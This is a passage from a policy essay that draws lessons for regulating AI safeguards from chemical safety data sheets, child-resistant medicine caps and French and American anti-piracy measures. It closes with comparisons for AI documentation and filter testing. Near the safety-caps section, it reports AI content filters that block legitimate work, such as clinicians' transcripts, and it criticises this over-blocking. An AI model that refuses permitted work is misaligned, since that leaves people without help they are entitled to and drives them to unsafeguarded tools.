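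The agency believes that compliance has improved. In an earlier round of about 1,200 inspections, described in ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance*, 52 per cent of companies had supplied faulty sheets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one counts companies and the newer one counts sheets. A company with one faulty sheet among five would raise the older figure more than the newer one.

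ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) covers 898 inspection visits to companies in 29 countries, including 519 companies that used chemicals in their own work. Of these users, 24 per cent had not received the exposure scenarios, and 92 per cent of that group had never asked their supplier why. Most of them had received an ordinary safety data sheet, so they may not have known that anything was missing. Among companies that mix or resell chemicals, 86 per cent of those with missing scenarios had asked.

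This is discouraging for a duty to assist on request. The screening firm's five programmers know as little about training data as a furniture workshop knows about toxicology, so they may not notice a gap in the documentation either. Information also travelled poorly back to suppliers. Of the mixers and resellers that found a use their supplier hadn't covered, 70 per cent didn't tell the supplier.

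Among users that did receive scenarios, 75 per cent reported applying the safety measures unchanged, and the rest had adapted them with information from the supplier. The inspectors didn't check whether the measures suited the workplace. Suppliers had often copied the scenarios from their own safety assessments, in which ECHA's specialists found serious faults, including incomplete scenarios and vague protective measures. Some customers may therefore have followed poor instructions. The agency also warns that the inspected companies don't necessarily represent the European market.

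Otten, Marquart and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments*, looked more closely at whether people understand the information. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people, mainly at Dutch companies and trade associations, and discussed the results with participants from ten countries. People who use chemicals at work barely knew about exposure scenarios, and those who did generally found them too long and complex. Understanding was worse further down the supply chain and in smaller companies. The researchers recommend shorter documents for small employers, with icons and less jargon.

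The chemical industry's research programme paid for that study, and 21 interviews are too few to show how common each problem is. A survey for the German Environment Agency also drew too few responses to show this. For *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure*, Krause, Stoesser and colleagues (2025) contacted more than 300 industry representatives about one chemical and received nine replies.

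None of this research measured injuries or illness, so it can't show how much harm the sheets prevent. It does show that a regulator can get documents delivered and still have trouble with their quality. Like the chemicals inspectors, the AI Office could check a sample of completed documentation forms for accuracy. It has a few dozen model providers to supervise, so it could even check every form.

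### Child-resistant medicine bottles

A child-resistant medicine bottle protects people who never read its label. The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers many hazardous household products, including most oral prescription medicines. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) describes the required packaging as child-resistant and adult-friendly. Manufacturers test it on children aged about four. At least 85 per cent must fail to open it within five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must still have failed after a demonstration and five more minutes. In a separate test, at least 90 per cent of older adults must open it and close it again.

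Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1996. Rodgers used the death rate of children under five from swallowing prescription medicines between 1964 and 1992. The packaging rule for these medicines took effect in 1974, so the data covered about ten years before the rule and 19 years under it. After allowing for the general decline in fatal accidents and changes in medicine use, Rodgers estimated that the rule had prevented up to 1.4 deaths per million children a year, a reduction of up to 45 per cent, or about 460 deaths in total. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the total at about 700 when aspirin is included.

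The rule applied to the whole country at once, so Rodgers had no group of children without it for comparison, and better statistics can't fully make up for that. Improvements in the treatment of poisoning could have saved some of the children whose survival the estimate credits to the rule. The commission also enforces the rule, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

The economist Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion in the 1980s, finding that the caps had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning among children. Poisonings from other painkillers rose faster after 1972 than expected from the earlier trend. Viscusi blamed a "lulling effect". Some parents leave a cap off because it is hard to open, while others put a bottle within reach because they think a child can't open it. If parents become careless with all their medicines, a rule about aspirin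 can increase poisonings from other drugs.

The two economists measured different things, so both sets of figures could be right. A child who swallows two tablets counts as a poisoning but will very probably survive. A stiff cap may give an adult time to arrive before the child swallows twenty, so deaths could fall even if poisonings didn't. Other poisonings may also have increased for a simpler reason, which is that Americans were switching from aspirin to paracetamol and more homes had a bottle of it.

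There is good evidence that adults defeat the packaging. In a report on children who had swallowed prescription medicines, CDC, the US public health agency, found that somebody had failed to close the cap properly in 18 per cent of incidents and had moved the medicine to another container in 25 per cent. Young children were still getting at medicines in 2017, when five American poison centres recorded 4,496 cases involving tablets and other solid medicines in eight months, according to a study described in Worst Pills, Best Pills. These figures don't prove Viscusi's theory, though, because people also left bottles open and moved pills to other containers before safety caps existed.

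Rodgers's estimate is the better guide to whether the rule was worthwhile. It is based on actual deaths from prescription medicines, so it already reflects any extra carelessness with those medicines. It could still miss extra deaths from products without safety caps. Carelessness probably offset some of the benefit, but offsetting all of it would have taken about 24 extra deaths a year from products other than prescription medicines.

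In the 1990s the commission began requiring child-resistant caps to be tested on people aged 50 to 70, who find stiff caps harder to open than the younger adults in earlier tests did. Some manufacturers have since added flow restrictors to bottles of liquid medicine, so that a child who finds one open can't drink much at once.

AI filters, like child-resistant caps, need to be tested on both the use they should prevent and the use they should allow. A firm whose filter keeps blocking legitimate work will try to switch it off, just as a grandparent with arthritis leaves the cap loose. The Swiss clinicians whose transcripts Microsoft's filter blocked had good reason to look for another service. A standard could require a filter to stop a minimum share of harmful requests and let through a minimum share of ordinary ones, but existing rules set neither figure.

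### Warnings and lawsuits against file-sharers

In 2009 France passed a law against online piracy known as HADOPI, after the agency it created. The law targets peer-to-peer networks, on which people's computers exchange files directly. Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* explains the three stages:

1. Copyright holders report an internet address that is sharing their works, and the agency sends the subscriber a warning.
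2. If the agency receives another report within six months, it sends a second warning that requires proof of receipt.
3. After a further report within a year, it can refer the case to a prosecutor.

Courts could originally suspend a subscriber's internet access for up to a month. Today a subscriber who lets others use the connection for piracy can be fined up to €1,500.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared weekly iTunes sales in France with sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. They used the natural logarithm of sales, so that a percentage change counted equally in large and small countries:

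effect = (France after − France before) − (others after − others before).

For songs, the result was 0.203, an increase of *e*<sup>0.203</sup> − 1, or about 22.5 per cent. Sales of rap and hip hop, which French users pirated most, rose by 30 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a group of genres that included classical music and jazz. One would expect this pattern if pirates had started to buy music, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

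French sales pulled ahead in spring 2009, when the debate in parliament made the news, but the agency did not send its first warnings until September 2010. Nobody had received a penalty by the end of the study. If the law caused the increase, people were responding to publicity or to a threat that nobody had yet carried out. Danaher and colleagues estimate that iTunes earned an extra €13.8 million a year, while the scheme reportedly cost about €12 million to run. They disclose that the record industry's international association paid Danaher to present the results.

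However, a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users found that those who thought they were more likely to be caught were no less likely to share files (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014, *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*). This result allows for the fact that experience of piracy also shapes people's view of the risk. On average, respondents put the chance of being caught at 36 per cent. Some people with many pirates among their friends seemed to have moved to websites that the agency didn't monitor.

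Arnold and colleagues theorise that the fear of being caught doesn't stop people from starting to pirate because, under a system of repeated warnings, the first offence carries no penalty. It is therefore rational to start and reconsider after a letter arrives. The same would apply to people who abuse an AI model if the company warns them before closing their accounts. Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise in iTunes sales to public education about lawful services. But the agency's publicity work began only in 2010, a year after sales had risen, so news coverage of the law is a more likely cause.

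A later study by Ruben Savelkoul of KU Leuven partly supports Danaher. Techdirt's *Study* reports that Savelkoul found higher digital music sales in France than in two comparison countries, mainly for popular artists.

Arcom, the regulator that now runs the scheme, presents it as a success. Its *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) reports that at each stage 75 per cent of the subscribers it warns don't reoffend, and that the number of people using peer-to-peer networks fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. But Arcom can detect and warn only people who share files on those networks, and by 2025, 80 per cent of French pirates used illegal streaming or direct downloads. Some of the people who seemed to stop had presumably switched to those methods, and faster internet connections would have drawn many to streaming anyway. As Danaher, Smith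 and Telang point out in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, comparing piracy before and after a policy can't isolate the policy's effect.

American record companies took a harsher approach and began suing individual file-sharers in 2003. According to Danaher and colleagues' summary of a 2006 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the lawsuits significantly reduced the amount of pirated music on offer, but a great deal remained. People who shared large numbers of files cut back much more than those who shared a few. The record companies mainly sued heavy sharers, so people seem to have responded to their own risk of a lawsuit, which fits Nagin's view that certainty matters more than severity.

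Warnings also require a regulator to connect people's names with what they download. In April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the scheme broke EU privacy law. The regulator may link a subscriber's identity to pirated works for the first two warnings, but it needs permission from a court or an independent authority to do so a third time. Musset (2026), in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice*, reports that four associations went back to court in September because the government hadn't complied. An AI user's prompts can reveal far more than a list of films, so a public authority matching them with names would probably face at least as strict a test.

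### When lawful services became convenient

People also pirate less when they can easily get the same thing legally. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes. *Converting Pirates without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher et al., 2010) compared piracy of those programmes with piracy of other broadcasters' shows, and found that piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4 per cent. When NBC returned nine months later, piracy fell by less, and the fall could have been due to chance. A lawful service may therefore be better at keeping customers than at winning them back from piracy. Aguiar and Waldfogel later found that the music service Spotify reduced piracy, but also reduced sales of downloads.

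The best-designed study is less encouraging. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2018) worked with a telecommunications company to offer 45 days of free films and series to randomly chosen households that used BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system. These households watched more television, but on average they were just as likely to go on using BitTorrent. The likelihood fell by 18 per cent among households whose tastes matched the films on offer, so price and convenience weren't enough if the service lacked what people wanted to watch.

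The evidence from France is also mixed. Arcom lists 512 lawful services, yet one internet user in four still pirated content in 2025. The share was about the same in 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026), although people were changing how they pirated.

Since 2022 France has also required internet companies to block more than 13,000 website addresses, which places the duty on intermediaries and not on users. The audience of illegal sites fell by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Many people moved again, to illegal subscriptions that deliver television channels over the internet, which 11 per cent of French internet users now have. Legouge (2026), in *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %*, also describes falling visits to pirate sites and growing use of illegal subscriptions. Blocking might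 still have reduced piracy overall, but the fall in visits to blocked sites overstates the reduction.

Lawful alternatives have a narrower role in AI than in online piracy. A pirate usually wants a film that a lawful service could sell, but no lawful product will satisfy the man who orders gravestone cards to frighten a particular woman. Making lawful use easy helps with people who have legitimate tasks, such as clinicians transcribing violent memories or security staff testing their own network. If a provider quickly gives them an approved way to work, they have less reason to turn to a model without safeguards.

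### How far the comparisons hold for AI

| | Safety data sheets | Safety caps | Action against piracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people use the help? | Often, but few users asked for missing scenarios | Usually, because every bottle came with a cap | Lawful services attracted people when they had the right films or music |
| Did it work without action by the user? | No | Yes, once an adult had closed the bottle | Warnings and lawful services didn't; blocking did until people found another source |
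| Could people switch to something else? | Seldom relevant, since most harm is accidental | A child could only find another container | Yes, within minutes |
| Best evidence | Inspections, with no data on injuries | 29 years of death rates, without a comparison group | Comparisons between countries and a randomised trial |

The results favour protection that works by default, but child-resistant medicine caps only have to stop toddlers, who are much easier to stop than adults who can search online. The caps are a good comparison for people who misuse AI on impulse, as many of Grok's users seem to have done, but piracy is a better one for people who already know what they want and are prepared to look for it. A regulator that relied on the medicine figures alone would expect far too much from filters.

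Models also change much faster than chemicals. If the screening firm again needs six weeks to get its questions about a new model answered, and the provider replaces the model every 13 weeks, the firm works with out-of-date answers for 6 ÷ 13, or 46 per cent, of the time. For a chemical whose data sheet changes every three years, the same delay would affect only about 4 per cent of the time. Otten and colleagues found that suppliers didn't consistently pass on updates even at that slower pace. AI documentation will need to reach customers automatically with each new version of the model, preferably in a form that their software can compare with the previous documentation.

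Providers can quickly change the protections built into a hosted model, which is mostly an advantage. A provider can correct a filter in an afternoon, while a bottle with a defective cap may sit in a cupboard for years. But a provider can also weaken a filter by mistake just as quickly.

The range of uses creates a harder problem. A safety cap does the same job in every home, but chemical suppliers already struggle to cover varied uses. In the 2017 inspections, about a third of the extended sheets contained more than ten exposure scenarios, and 77 per cent of suppliers sent every customer the same set. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including many its provider doesn't know about. No document can cover them all, so the provider would do better to let customers look up advice for their own use.

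AI providers that host their models can run randomized trials of safety measures, which the other regulators could not do. Rodgers had no comparison group because every American pharmacy had to change its bottles at once. A provider can give a new filter or warning to a random half of its customers for a month, then compare abuse reports and wrongly blocked requests between the halves. It shouldn't withhold protection against the most serious harms for an experiment, but it could compare two versions of a filter or two ways of presenting the same documentation. Such a trial would cost little and could settle the kinds of questions that researchers on safety caps and piracy still argue about decades later.
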